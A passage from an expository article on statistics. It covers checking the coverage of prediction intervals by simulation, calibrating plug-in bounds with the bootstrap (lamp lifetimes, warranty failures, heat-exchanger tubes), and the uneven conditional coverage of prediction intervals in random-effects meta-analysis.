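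A related mistake is to use the right design but calculate the standard error as if all the futures were independent. Scores from the same interval are correlated because they share its conditional coverage, C. With 4,000 data sets and 10,000 futures for each, treating the 40 million scores as independent gives a standard error of about 0.00003. If C has a standard deviation of 0.05, the correct value is about 0.0008, more than 20 times as large. Dividing the standard deviation of the S values of Ĉ by √S gives a valid standard error for any m.

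Some simulations save time by drawing one set of future values and scoring every interval against it. This is valid if Y is independent of the data, but the sampling error in the shared values affects every replication in the same direction. Increasing S doesn't remove that error. With 10,000 shared values and 95% coverage, its standard deviation can be as high as 0.0022.

#### Futures that depend on the data

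When Y and the data D are dependent, as in a time series, the simulated values of Y must be drawn from its distribution given D. *The Asymptotic Efficiency of Improved Prediction Intervals* (2009) defines conditional coverage for a later value of a series using the distribution of that value given the series so far.

Ignoring the dependence can make the coverage estimate badly wrong. Suppose each value of a series is 0.9 times the previous one plus normal noise with standard deviation σ, and the forecaster knows this. The interval 0.9 times the last value, plus or minus 1.96σ, has 95% coverage whatever the series has done so far. But if a simulation draws future values from the long-run distribution of the series (standard deviation about 2.3σ) regardless of the last value, the estimated coverage will be only about 47%.

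The warranty problem has the same structure, because a unit that has already failed can't fail again. With a single future per data set, the simplest way to get the dependence right is to simulate complete lifetimes for all 10,000 units, give the method only the data from the first 48 months, and count the failures in the next 12. To draw many futures for one data set, the simulation has to hold the first 48 months fixed and redraw only what happens afterwards, for example from the binomial distribution described above.

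#### Coverage at other parameter values

A simulation at one θ estimates coverage only at that θ. This is enough for the normal interval, because neither μ nor σ affects the distribution of C(D). Most methods lack this property, so a simulation study usually repeats the whole algorithm over a grid of parameter values and sample sizes. Theory can reduce the grid. For example, one value of a parameter is enough if changing that parameter only shifts the data, the interval and the predictand by the same amount.

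A simulation that draws a new θ for each replication estimates coverage averaged over the chosen distribution of θ. A method could do well on that average while covering too little at some parameter values and too much at others. Principato, Stoltz and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction for Hierarchical Data*, use this design for forecasts of quantities that add up, such as regional and national electricity use. In each of 1,000 runs, they draw a new relationship between the explanatory variables and the outcomes, generate a million observations, and set aside 200,000 as a test set. Changing the relationship between runs is reasonable for estimating coverage, because conformal methods guarantee their average coverage whatever the relationship is. But it also makes the interval widths vary a great deal between runs, which is how Principato and colleagues explain their large standard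 errors for width.

Large grids also produce false alarms. Suppose a method has exactly 95% coverage in all 120 scenarios of a study that uses 5,000 single futures in each. About six scenarios will be more than two standard errors from 95% by chance, and the worst will typically be off by 0.8 or 0.9 points. It therefore makes sense to rerun a scenario with new random numbers before concluding that the method fails there. A grid can also miss a real failure, because coverage may be poor at a parameter value between the grid points.

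### Two published designs

Two recent papers on meta-analysis made opposite choices about futures when estimating coverage. A meta-analysis combines the results of separate studies of the same question. Both papers assume that the true effect varies from study to study, with mean μ and variance τ², and both predict the true effect in a new study.

Kronthaler and Held (2025), in *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis based on confidence distributions and Edgington's method*, check each interval against 10,000 simulated future effects. They simulate 4,000 meta-analyses in each of 120 scenarios, which combine five values for the number of studies (from 3 to 50), four levels of variation between studies, three values for the number of large studies, and two shapes for the distribution of true effects.

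Their appendix explains how they chose 4,000. They wanted the standard error of the average coverage to be at most 0.005. In a pilot simulation, the variance of coverage between meta-analyses reached 0.05 for one of the methods. Dividing 0.05 by 0.005² gives 2,000, and they doubled this in case other scenarios had a higher variance. The 0.05 must be a variance, because a standard deviation of 0.05 would have required only 100 meta-analyses. It corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.22, which is much larger than in the normal examples above.

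A variance of 0.05 was possible because the method ignores the uncertainty in τ² and its average coverage was well below 95% in some scenarios, which raised the limit c(1 − c). For a method with 95% unconditional coverage, the limit is 0.0475.

Simulating 10,000 futures per interval adds little error to the average coverage. Kronthaler and Held calculate that the estimated coverage of a single interval has a standard error of at most 0.005, reached when its true coverage is 50%. That is a variance of 0.000025, compared with 0.05 between meta-analyses. With 100 futures per interval, the worst-case standard error of the average would have risen only from about 0.0035 to 0.0036.

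The large number of futures is useful because Kronthaler and Held also publish histograms of conditional coverage, with 20 bins of width 0.05. With 100 futures, the noise in a single coverage estimate could have a standard deviation as large as the width of a bin. With 10,000, it is at most a tenth of that width. The extra futures add little computing time, since Kronthaler and Held's most complete method takes four to eight seconds to compute one interval.

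They could have avoided this noise by computing coverage exactly. The simulation's μ and τ are known, and in half of the scenarios the new study's effect has a normal distribution, so the exact coverage of an interval from L to U in those scenarios is Φ((U − μ)/τ) − Φ((L − μ)/τ). The skewed distribution in the other half also has a computable distribution function. When τ is zero, every study has the same true effect, so conditional coverage is either 0% or 100%, and one future would have given the same result as 10,000.

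In *Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation*, Noma and Schwarzer (2026) simulate 5,000 meta-analyses per scenario and draw one future effect for each. They vary τ² from 0.01 to 0.20 with 5 or 10 studies, then vary the number of studies from 4 to 20 with τ² fixed at 0.10 or 0.20. They use the same value of μ in every scenario because μ only sets the location of the effects and does not materially affect coverage or width.

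| | Kronthaler and Held | Noma and Schwarzer |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated meta-analyses per scenario | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Futures per meta-analysis | 10,000 | 1 |
| Standard error if c = 0.95 and C has standard deviation 0.05 | 0.0008 | 0.0031 |
| Standard error if c = 0.80 and C has variance 0.05 | 0.0035 | 0.0057 |
| Can show the spread of conditional coverage | Yes | No |
| Draws used to compute each simulation-based interval | 100,000 | 5,000 |

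The single-future design is adequate for estimating average coverage. It meets Kronthaler and Held's target of 0.005 whenever a method's coverage is above about 85%, and below that the shortfall in coverage is so large that the extra error hardly matters. The design is less suited to comparing good methods, whose coverages may differ by less than a percentage point. Scoring all the methods on the same meta-analyses and futures would make these comparisons more precise, as in the example of the two upper bounds.

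Many futures help less in the table's second example, where conditional coverage varies most. Kronthaler and Held score 8,000 times as many futures in total, but this reduces the standard error by a factor of only about 1.6. Most of the remaining error comes from variation between the meta-analyses, and only simulating more of them would reduce it.

The single-future design loses information about conditional coverage. If a method covers 95% of future effects on average, we can't tell from Noma and Schwarzer's results whether most meta-analyses get an interval with about 95% coverage or some get close to 100% and others much less. They could have found out from the same 5,000 meta-analyses by calculating each interval's coverage with the normal formula, which would have taken almost no extra computation.

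When the one bootstrap method in Kronthaler and Held's comparison failed to produce an interval, they dropped that simulated meta-analysis for every method. This happened in 37 of 480,000 meta-analyses, all with only three studies. No scenario lost more than 9 of its 4,000 meta-analyses, so dropping them could have changed average coverage by at most about 0.2 percentage points. With a higher failure rate, the average over the remaining data sets would no longer estimate unconditional coverage, because methods tend to fail on unusual data sets.

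## Using simulation to correct an interval's average coverage

A simulation that shows a method falling short of 95% coverage can also help correct the method. The forecaster doesn't know the true parameters, but can run the simulation at the estimated ones, measure the shortfall and widen the interval to make up for it. Statisticians call this calibration and mostly apply it to plug-in intervals, which are easy to compute for almost any model.

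### The shortfall of a plug-in bound

The exponential distribution, which models lifetimes when the failure rate is constant, gives formulas for everything we need. Suppose 10 lamps last 1,000 hours on average, and we want an upper bound that the lifetime of an eleventh has a 95% chance of falling below. A lamp outlasts kθ with probability e^(−k), where θ is the true mean lifetime. This probability is 5% when k = 2.996, so if we knew θ, the bound would be 2.996θ. The plug-in bound replaces θ with the sample mean x̄, giving 2.996x̄, or 2,996 hours.

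The conditional coverage of this bound is

C(D) = 1 − exp(−2.996·x̄/θ).

With 10 lifetimes, the standard error of x̄ is 0.316θ. Coverage is 95% if x̄ equals θ, 87.1% if x̄ is one standard error too low, and 98.1% if it is one standard error too high. An underestimate costs 7.9 points and an equally large overestimate gains only 3.1, so the average is below 95%. Averaging over the distribution of x̄ gives the unconditional coverage,

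1 − (1 + 2.996/n)^(−n),

which is 92.7% for n = 10.

The size of the shortfall follows from the expansion used earlier for plug-in bounds. The linear term averages to zero because x̄ is unbiased. The squared term averages to half the second derivative of the coverage formula times the variance of x̄, θ²/n, which comes to −(2.996²·0.05)/(2n), or about −0.224/n. This gives a shortfall of 2.2 points with 10 lifetimes (the true figure is 2.3) and 0.22 points with 100. In other models the estimate may also be biased, which adds a second term of order 1/n that can have either sign.

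To get exactly 95% average coverage, we replace 2.996 with the k that solves (1 + k/n)^(−n) = 0.05. For n = 10 this is 3.493, so the exact bound is 3,493 hours. This is the 96.96th percentile of the fitted exponential distribution, so a plug-in bound with 96.96% nominal coverage has 95% average coverage.

### The calibration bootstrap

In most models nobody has a formula for the right percentile. Cox proposed a large-sample approximation in 1975, but it requires a derivation for each model that is often intractable. Beran's method in *Calibrating prediction regions* finds the percentile by simulation instead. It is a bootstrap, meaning that it simulates new data sets from a model fitted to the real one. For the lamps, it works like this:

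1. Fit the model to the real data. The fitted distribution is exponential with a mean of 1,000 hours.
2. Draw a simulated sample of 10 lifetimes from the fitted distribution.
3. Fit the model again to the simulated sample, which gives a new mean x̄*.
4. Draw a future lifetime y* from the distribution in step 1, which plays the part of the truth.
5. Find the percentile at which y* falls in the distribution from step 3, u* = 1 − exp(−y*/x̄*).
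6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 many times, and find the value that 95% of the u* do not exceed.
7. Use that percentile of the original fitted distribution as the upper bound.

Suppose one simulated sample has a mean of 800 hours and the future lifetime is 2,600 hours. Then u*, the level at which the plug-in bound equals the future lifetime, is 96.1%. A 95% plug-in bound from that sample would be 2,397 hours, which is below the future lifetime. In general, a plug-in bound at level u contains the future value exactly when u* is at most u. The share of u* values at or below u is therefore the plug-in method's coverage at level u, and a single simulation gives the coverage at every level. Here, 92.7% of the u* values are at or below 95%, so the 95% plug-in bound has 92.7% coverage. Raising the level to 96.96% gives 95% coverage.

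Calibration is exact for the lamps, apart from Monte Carlo error, because the ratio y*/x̄* has the same distribution whatever the mean. Simulating with a mean of 1,000 hours instead of the true θ therefore makes no difference. Tian and colleagues show in their 2022 review that calibration is also exact for complete samples from any location-scale family, a set of distributions that differ only by shifting and stretching. For normal data, calibration reproduces the t interval.

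When the ratio is not a pivot, the coverage shortfall is c(θ)/n, where c(θ) depends on the unknown parameters, and the simulation estimates it as c(θ̂)/n. The estimate θ̂ typically has an error of order 1/√n, but these errors mostly cancel over repeated samples, so calibration reduces the average coverage error to the 1/n² rate that Beran proved.

A cruder correction to the lamp example, which needs no simulation, is to add the predicted shortfall of 0.224/n to the nominal level. With 10 lifetimes, this means using the 97.24th percentile, which has an unconditional coverage of 95.35%. With 100 lifetimes, the coverage is 95.003%. The remaining error is of order 1/n², so ten times as much data divides it by about 120, compared with about 10 for the uncorrected bound.

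The number of simulated samples, B, has to be large. In *Statistical Prediction Based on Censored Life Data*, Escobar and Meeker (1999) note that about 2,000 is often suggested for confidence intervals, but they use 100,000 for prediction because a single future observation varies so much. With B = 2,000, the coverage of the chosen percentile would have a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points, more than twice the shortfall of the plug-in bound with 100 lifetimes. Where possible, they also recommend averaging exact conditional coverages, as in the exact scoring described earlier, instead of simulating future observations. For 10 lamps, this gives the same precision with about a nineteenth of the samples.

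Their first example is a test of 23 ball bearings that stopped at 80 million cycles, when 15 had failed. Assuming a lognormal distribution, the plug-in 90% interval for the life of another bearing runs from 26.1 to 157.1 million cycles. Calibration replaces the two 95% bounds with bounds at 96.4% and 96.7%, which widens the interval to 24.0 to 174.4 million cycles. Because the test stopped at 80 million cycles, the upper end relies heavily on the lognormal assumption.

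The problem is harder when toxicologists check whether a new control group looks like earlier ones, because they may sort animals into several categories, such as alive, malformed and dead, and want limits that hold for all the categories at once. *Prediction intervals for overdispersed multinomial data with application to historical controls* (Budig, Schaarschmidt and Menssen, 2026) compares normal approximations with calibrated limits. Most of the calibrated methods adjust a multiple of the standard error, rather than a percentile, until the limits contain the simulated future counts often enough. The normal approximations' coverage is often too low, especially with few earlier studies. Methods that calibrate each category separately generally come closer to the nominal level.

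### Conditional coverage after calibration

Calibration raises the lamp bound from 2.996x̄ to 3.493x̄ for every sample. If x̄ is one standard error too low, conditional coverage rises from 87.1% to 90.8%. If x̄ is one standard error too high, it rises from 98.1% to 99.0%. The share of samples with coverage below the nominal 95% falls from 54% to 36%.

With 10 lifetimes, calibration also reduces the standard deviation of conditional coverage from 6.2 points to 5.0, because the longer bound is in a flatter part of the distribution. With 100 lifetimes, the standard deviation falls only from 1.55 points to 1.51, consistent with Beran's result that calibration leaves the spread unchanged to a first approximation.

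### Predicting failures among units already in service

Plug-in error is a small-sample problem for the lamps, but it never goes away for the warranty problem, which has 80 failures among 10,000 units. That example comes from Escobar and Meeker, who call the product "Product-A". They fitted a Weibull distribution, which allows the failure rate to change with age. Under the fitted model, each surviving unit has a 0.323% chance of failing in the next 12 months, so the predicted number of failures is 32. The plug-in 95% upper bound is 42.

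Tian and colleagues give the limit of such a bound's coverage in a theorem in their 2020 paper. Let v be the variance that comes from estimating the failure probability, divided by the variance of the binomial scatter in the count itself. Since the two sources of error grow at the same rate, v settles at a constant. The total prediction error has 1 + v times the variance of the scatter alone, but the plug-in bound allows only for the scatter. Their limit for the coverage of a 95% upper bound, which they write as an integral, simplifies to

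Φ(1.645/√(1 + v)).

| v | Limiting coverage of the plug-in 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 92.9% |
| 1 | 87.8% |
| 4 | 76.9% |
| 9 | 69.9% |

For the Weibull distribution fitted to Product-A, a large-sample calculation gives v ≈ 0.96, so estimation error contributes almost as much variance as chance does. The limiting coverage is then about 88%, and it would be the same with a million units and 8,000 failures.

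The theorem also shows that the largest gap between the fitted and true distribution functions of Y tends to a random quantity as the sample grows, whereas in ordinary problems it tends to zero. With v = 0.96, the gap is more than 26 percentage points in half of all data sets, at any large n.

#### Why calibration still works

To calibrate the Product-A bound, we simulate 10,000 lifetimes from the fitted Weibull distribution, censor them at 48 months, count the failures r* and refit the model to get a new failure probability p̂*. We then draw the future count y* from a binomial distribution with 10,000 − r* trials and the original estimated failure probability, 0.323%. Next, we compute u*, the probability that a binomial count with the same number of trials and failure probability p̂* is at most y*. The remaining steps are the same as before.

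Beran's proof doesn't apply here because it assumes that the plug-in method is right in large samples. Tian and colleagues therefore prove separately that calibrated bounds have the correct coverage in the limit. Their main condition is that the bootstrap reproduces the sampling distribution of the parameter estimates. The u* values don't become evenly spread between 0 and 1 as n grows, but calibration only requires them to have the same distribution as the real u. They do in the limit, because the simulation has nearly the right v. The theorem doesn't give the rate at which the coverage converges.

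In large samples, calibration amounts to using the percentile Φ(1.645·√(1 + v)), which is 98.9% for v = 0.96. Escobar and Meeker's simulation gives 98.6%, and their calibrated upper bound is 45 failures. Tian and colleagues get 46 from the same data. This difference is unsurprising, since changing the percentile by half a percentage point that far into the tail moves the bound by about one failure.

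The average coverage is now right, but conditional coverage varies more than it did for the lamps, and more data doesn't reduce the variation. In large samples, the conditional coverage of the calibrated bound is about Φ(2.30 + 0.98Z), where Z is the number of standard errors by which the estimated failure probability exceeds the true one. Coverage is 98.9% if the estimate is exactly right, 90.7% if it is one standard error too low, and about 63% if it is two standard errors too low. None of these figures depends on n, so conditional coverage doesn't converge even at the slow rate in Beran's 1992 theorem.

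#### Calibration and its rivals

A simpler use of the bootstrap, which Tian and colleagues call the direct bootstrap, computes the predictive distribution of Y for each simulated estimate of the parameters, averages these distributions, and takes the interval's bounds from the average. This helps little when predicting one new observation. In the lamp example, it removes only about a third of the plug-in interval's coverage shortfall in large samples. In the 2022 review's simulations with gamma and inverse Gaussian data, the direct bootstrap does no better than the plug-in method, and calibration has the best coverage.

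For failures among units already in service, the ranking reverses, because averaging over the simulated estimates adds the missing estimation variance to the binomial variance. Tian and colleagues' 2020 simulations cover 120 combinations of Weibull shape, expected number of failures, share of units failed so far and length of forecast, with 5,000 data sets per combination and 5,000 bootstrap samples per data set. The plug-in method's coverage is further off when a smaller share of the units has failed. In the same cases, calibration gives upper bounds that cover too little and lower bounds that cover too much. The share hardly affects the direct bootstrap, whose upper bounds are only slightly conservative. A variant, the GPQ bootstrap, reverses the simulated errors, so a simulated estimate that is too low implies a true value above the real estimate. It performs about as well as the direct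 bootstrap except when the expected number of failures is only five.

Tian and colleagues attribute calibration's weakness to step 2, which simulates a new number of surviving units even though the forecaster knows the real number. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because calibration does worst when few units have failed, and the number of survivors then barely changes between simulated samples. Another likely cause is that v is large in these cases, so calibration has to go far into the tail of a binomial distribution that is much narrower than the real uncertainty.

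A second example from the same paper is an extreme case of this. Of 20,000 heat-exchanger tubes in service at nuclear plants, 8 cracked in the first three years, and the operators needed to know how many more would crack by the end of year ten.

| Method | Product-A, 95% lower and upper bounds | Heat-exchanger tubes, 95% lower and upper bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 23 and 42 | 138 and 180 |
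| Calibration | 20 and 46 | Not computable |
| Direct bootstrap | 20 and 47 | 28 and 4,343 |
| GPQ bootstrap | 20 and 47 | 23 and 1,890 |

The same rough calculation as for Product-A puts v at around 220 for the tubes. Calibration would need a bound about 25 standard deviations above the prediction, and ordinary computer arithmetic rounds its percentile to 100%. The two bootstrap methods give answers, but their upper bounds differ by a factor of more than two, and Tian and colleagues say the results are useful mainly as a warning of how uncertain the forecast is. The plug-in interval, 138 to 180, doesn't reflect that uncertainty.

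Very small counts cause a different problem, because a bound on a count can only move in whole units and so its coverage jumps as the parameters change. In *Coverage Properties of Weibull Prediction Interval Procedures*, Meng and Meeker (2019) found exceptional cases of this kind in which even calibrated bounds perform poorly.

The same prediction problem arises in clinical trials, where the timing of an analysis often depends on how many patients have relapsed or died. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Future Event Counts at Interim Analyses of Time-to-Event Trials*, Ratti, Perlino and colleagues (2026) found only two earlier methods for putting an interval around the number of further events by a given date, both plug-in methods. They extended the direct bootstrap to patients who joined at different times and have different risks. Each replication simulates new patient histories to re-estimate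 the model, but always predicts events for the real patients still at risk. If the simulation also replaced those patients, it would average over groups of patients who aren't in the trial.

None of these corrections helps if the model is wrong, because every simulated data set comes from the fitted model. Tian and colleagues warn that if lifetimes follow a Weibull distribution and the forecaster fits a lognormal one, the intervals will predict too few failures whichever method produced them. With 80 failures among 10,000 units, the data give little evidence about which distribution is right. Tian and colleagues recommend choosing it from knowledge of how the product fails or, if that isn't possible, comparing the results from several distributions.

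## Uneven coverage behind a correct average: prediction intervals in meta-analysis

Calibration can bring a method's average coverage to 95%, but it does little to reduce the spread around that average. The spread is especially large in medical meta-analysis, where researchers often have only four or five studies to combine.

The two simulation designs described earlier use the random-effects model, in which true effects vary between studies with mean μ and variance τ², called the heterogeneity. The estimate from each of the K studies is that study's true effect plus sampling error. The prediction interval is meant to contain the true effect in a new study, so its conditional coverage is the share of the distribution of true effects that lies between its endpoints.

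Most meta-analyses report a confidence interval for the average effect, μ. Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* that people sometimes mistake this interval for a measure of how much effects vary. A treatment can be clearly beneficial on average and still do harm in some settings.

### The standard interval

Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter proposed the usual prediction interval (the HTS interval) in 2009:

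μ̂ ± t · √(τ̂² + SE²)

Here μ̂ is a weighted mean of the study results, SE is its standard error, τ̂² is the estimated heterogeneity, and t is a quantile of the t distribution with K − 2 degrees of freedom. The formula resembles the one for a normal sample. τ̂² accounts for the scatter of the new effect, and SE² accounts for the error in μ̂.

In a normal sample, the t multiplier exactly accounts for the error in s. In meta-analysis, it does so only approximately. Jackson and White (2018), in *When should meta-analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?*, call this approximation "ad hoc". According to Nagashima, Noma and Furukawa (2019), in *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis*, it is appropriate only when there are many studies and the heterogeneity is large.

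The main difficulty is estimating τ². Study results vary both because the true effects differ and because of sampling error, so estimating τ² requires subtracting the variance due to sampling error. If every study has the same sampling variance σ², the usual estimate is the sample variance of the study results minus σ², or zero if that is negative. With few studies, the results often lie close together by chance, and the estimate is zero even though the true effects differ.

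Partlett and Riley (2016), in *Random effects meta-analysis*, simulated 10,000 meta-analyses for each of many scenarios and checked whether each prediction interval contained one new true effect. The last column below gives their results for equally precise studies with τ² at half the sampling variance. The other columns follow from the chi-squared and normal distributions, assuming the sampling variance is known.

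| Studies | Share of meta-analyses with τ̂² = 0 | Average coverage of the HTS interval in those cases | Unconditional coverage in Partlett and Riley's simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 49% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 38% | 89% | 95.0% |
| 7 | 32% | 75% | 89.6% |
| 10 | 26% | 63% | 87.2% |

With three studies the t multiplier is 12.7, so the interval is very wide even when τ̂² is zero. With ten studies the multiplier is only 2.3, which is far too small to make up for leaving out the heterogeneity. This is why average coverage gets worse as the number of studies rises from three to ten. Coverage eventually recovers as more studies are added, because zero estimates become rare.

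The method does much better when the true effects differ a lot. Partlett and Riley found coverage within half a percentage point of 95% when there were at least five equally precise studies and τ² was ten times the sampling variance.

### The parametric bootstrap interval

Nagashima and colleagues avoid relying on a single estimate of τ². Despite its name, their parametric bootstrap does not simulate new data sets as the calibration bootstrap does. In outline, it works like this:

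1. Draw a plausible value of τ², given how much the study results vary.
2. Recompute the weighted mean of the studies and its standard error using that value.
3. Draw a standard normal value Z and a value T from the t distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom, and compute a possible new effect: the mean, plus Z times τ, minus T times the standard error.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 thousands of times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the possible new effects.

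Step 1 draws τ² from a confidence distribution, which combines the confidence intervals for τ² at every level into one distribution. Suppose five equally precise studies vary exactly as much as sampling error alone would produce on average, so that τ̂² is zero. About 41% of the draws are then zero, but 5% are more than 4.6 times the sampling variance. The bootstrap interval allows for heterogeneity this large, whereas the HTS interval takes the heterogeneity to be zero.

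In the main simulation, with 3 to 25 studies, the bootstrap's unconditional coverage was close to 95% in almost every setting. The lowest figure was 93.6%, for three studies with very little heterogeneity. The HTS interval's coverage was about 90%.

### Coverage interval by interval

Those simulations checked each interval against a single new effect, so they could estimate only average coverage. In *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026) instead calculated the conditional coverage of every simulated interval and plotted the results as histograms.

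They compared eight methods: the bootstrap, six versions of the HTS interval, and an "ensemble" method that pulls the study results towards their mean and takes percentiles. Their 3,024 scenarios combine nine numbers of studies (from 3 to 100), eight patterns of study size, seven values of τ² and six shapes for the distribution of true effects. They simulated 5,000 meta-analyses per scenario, but only 1,000 for the bootstrap, which takes much longer to compute. With 1,000 meta-analyses, the standard error of an average coverage near 95% is at most 0.7 percentage points.

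In one scenario, with five studies of 100 patients each and τ² equal to 2.5 times the sampling variance, the bootstrap prediction intervals have average coverage of about 95%, as intended. But about 60% of the intervals cover more than 99% of the true effects, very few have coverage near 95%, and a few cover only 20% to 60%. The 40% that cover less than 99% must therefore average about 88%.

As in the battery example, this happens because an interval that is too narrow loses more coverage than one that is too wide by the same amount gains.

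Much of this unevenness would remain even if the studies had no sampling error. The five true effects would then be an ordinary normal sample, for which the t interval is exact. About half of those exact intervals would also have coverage above 99%, by the formulas given earlier. The bootstrap result is therefore due more to the small number of studies than to any defect in the method.

Coverage becomes more even as the number of studies grows, but slowly. Mátrai and colleagues found that the coverage histograms for every method were strongly skewed to the left unless the number of studies was very large. With 100 studies and high heterogeneity, nearly all the bootstrap intervals had coverage close to 95%.

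When heterogeneity was low, the histograms became concentrated more slowly, and those for the HTS intervals had more than one peak. With 30 studies and τ² equal to half the sampling variance, one peak was at a coverage of about 40%. Mátrai and colleagues attribute this peak to zero estimates of τ². The calculation behind the table above supports their explanation. For 30 studies, it gives a zero estimate in about 9% of meta-analyses, and coverage in those cases averages 39%.

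Zero estimates of heterogeneity are even worse for the ensemble method, because its interval then shrinks to a single point with no coverage. With few studies and low heterogeneity, its most common coverage was 0%.

The histograms looked much the same when the true effects had a skewed or two-peaked distribution. With a uniform distribution, in which all effects within a fixed range are equally likely, many intervals had coverage above 99% regardless of the number of studies. This happens because the full range of a uniform distribution is only about 5% longer than its central 95%, so an interval that is slightly too long can cover the whole range.

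### Seven trials of an antidepressant

Mátrai and colleagues illustrate the problem using a 2016 meta-analysis by Thase and colleagues of vortioxetine, a drug for depression. Seven trials compared a 10 mg dose with placebo on a 60-point symptom scale, where a two-point reduction generally counts as clinically meaningful. On average, the drug reduced scores by 3.57 points more than placebo, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.17 to 4.97. Individual trial results ranged from 0.78 to 7.18 points. I², the estimated share of the variation in results that comes from real differences between studies, was 65%.

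The bootstrap prediction interval runs from a reduction of 8.1 points to an increase of 0.94, so it includes the possibility that the drug does nothing or makes patients slightly worse. The HTS intervals with a t multiplier are a little shorter and also include zero. The ensemble interval and the HTS interval with a normal multiplier (1.96) exclude zero.

The choice of multiplier alone can change the conclusion. The published figures imply that the estimated standard deviation of the true effects is roughly 1.5 points. From that value, the HTS formula gives an interval of about −7.9 to 0.7 using the t multiplier, 2.57, and about −6.9 to −0.3 using 1.96, so only the first interval includes zero.

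To see how far to trust these intervals, Mátrai and colleagues looked up a similar scenario in their simulations, with seven studies of 100 patients and an average I² of 71%.

| Method | Vortioxetine interval includes zero | Mean coverage | Median coverage | Average length compared with the true 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric bootstrap | Yes | About 94% | 98–99% | 30% longer |
| HTS, t multiplier | Yes | 80–90% | 98–99% | 30% longer |
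| HTS, normal multiplier | No | 80–90% | Below 95% | About the same |
| Ensemble | No | 80–90% | Below 95% | 10% longer |

In the second row, the HTS intervals are 30% too long on average and at least half of them cover 98% or more of the true effects, yet their mean coverage is no more than 90%. The very long intervals raise the average length without adding much coverage, and the short ones pull the mean coverage down. Someone who saw only the mean coverage might conclude that the typical HTS interval is too short, when it is too long.

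The bootstrap is the only one of these methods whose average coverage is close to the nominal level. Even so, nobody can tell from the seven trials whether the interval from −8.1 to 0.94 covers 99% of the true effects or 70%. According to the simulation, 99% is more likely if the chosen scenario resembles the truth, but the heterogeneity in that scenario is itself a guess based on the same seven trials.

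### What the other recent simulations measured

Kronthaler and Held examined both the average and the distribution of coverage, although average coverage was their main outcome. Like the bootstrap, their methods draw τ² from a confidence distribution, but they draw the mean effect from a second confidence distribution, made by summing the studies' p-values. The prediction interval can therefore be asymmetric when the study results are.

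Both their most complete method and a simplified version of it had average coverage close to 95% in most scenarios with real heterogeneity, as did the bootstrap. The coverage of a version that treats τ̂² as the true value often fell below 80% with three studies. When heterogeneity made up 30% or 60% of the total variance, the HTS interval's coverage was too high with three studies and too low with 5 to 50.

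Kronthaler and Held's histograms also agree with those of Mátrai and colleagues. At those two levels of heterogeneity, the HTS interval's conditional coverage often had one peak near 95% and another around 50%. The three better methods had similar histograms to one another. Kronthaler and Held nevertheless call their methods well calibrated based on the averages.

One of their examples shows how much the averages leave open. Seven trials tested whether corticosteroids reduce deaths among hospitalised COVID-19 patients. The estimate of τ² was 0.03, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0 to 2.13. On the log odds ratio scale, where negative values favour treatment, the methods gave these 95% prediction intervals:

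| Method | Interval | Width |
|---|---|---|
| HTS | −0.95 to 0.23 | 1.18 |
| Parametric bootstrap | −1.12 to 0.64 | 1.76 |
| Kronthaler and Held's full method | −1.45 to 1.25 | 2.70 |

The last two methods both have average coverage close to 95% in simulations, but one interval is about 50% wider than the other. The wider interval contains the narrower one, so its conditional coverage is higher in this case, but we can't say whose is closer to 95%.

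Noma and Schwarzer examined only average coverage. Their method draws τ² from the same confidence distribution as the bootstrap, then the mean effect from a normal distribution given that τ², and then a new effect. They found that coverage of the HTS interval and related intervals fell well short of 95%, most clearly with five studies and small to moderate heterogeneity. The bootstrap's coverage was generally close to 95%. The new method's coverage was as high or higher, with slightly wider intervals and mild overcoverage in some scenarios with few studies and low heterogeneity.

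The new method's higher average coverage is useful because the bootstrap's was sometimes a little too low, but it doesn't show how many of the new intervals still have very low coverage.

### Does the interval contain 95% of true effects?

Mátrai and colleagues worry that readers will take a 95% prediction interval to be a range that contains 95% of the true effects. Descriptions of it as the range of "plausible" or "expected" effects encourage this reading. Partlett and Riley come close to it in an example with seven trials of blood pressure treatment. Because none of the prediction intervals included zero, they wrote that treatment was likely to be effective "in at least 95% of settings", though they also warned that the intervals might be too short. A 95% prediction interval isn't guaranteed to contain at least 95% of the true effects.

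According to *Report tau or exp(tau) rather than tau-squared in random-effects meta-analyses* (2026), the common reading is roughly right when the estimates of μ and τ are close to the truth, there are more than a few studies, and the error in μ̂ is small compared with τ̂. Readers can check the last two conditions, but not the first.

Mátrai and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they say it "will not be true" that about 95% of future studies will fall within a published interval. It may be true of a particular interval, but there is no good reason to expect it when the meta-analysis includes few studies. A separate problem is that the interval is for true effects, whereas the results of future studies also include sampling error. In the scenario with five studies of 100 patients, a correctly centred interval containing exactly 95% of true effects would contain only about 90% of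 the results of new studies of the same size.

Mátrai and colleagues also suggest that excessive coverage helps explain a well-known finding by IntHout and colleagues, who recalculated 479 statistically significant meta-analyses from the Cochrane database of medical reviews. In 72% of them, the 95% prediction interval included no effect. The median number of studies was only four, and intervals from so few studies usually cover more than 95% of true effects. The explanation is plausible, but Mátrai and colleagues did not estimate how many of the intervals would still include no effect if τ² were known. Some of the treatments probably do have no benefit in some settings.

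#### The case for the average

Average coverage is still a sensible minimum standard. Prediction intervals are supposed to have the correct average coverage, and checking it reveals failures such as the HTS interval's 87% coverage with ten studies.

Even a better method could not bring every interval's coverage close to 95%. With five studies, this is impossible even when the effects are measured perfectly, as the comparison with the exact normal interval showed. Rejecting every method with uneven coverage would leave no method for small meta-analyses.

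Mátrai and colleagues advise against using prediction intervals to calculate the size of a new trial, because that calculation depends on the coverage of a single interval. The data may also suggest that a particular interval is unreliable. For example, if ten studies give a τ̂² of zero but there are reasons to expect real differences between settings, an HTS interval is probably too narrow, even if the method performs tolerably on average.

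Researchers disagree about how many studies a prediction interval needs. Nagashima and colleagues consider the bootstrap valid with three, and the Cochrane Handbook encourages prediction intervals with five or more, if there is no sign that small studies give systematically different results. Mátrai and colleagues recommend using the bootstrap with at least 15 studies if I² is above 50% and at least 30 if it is below.

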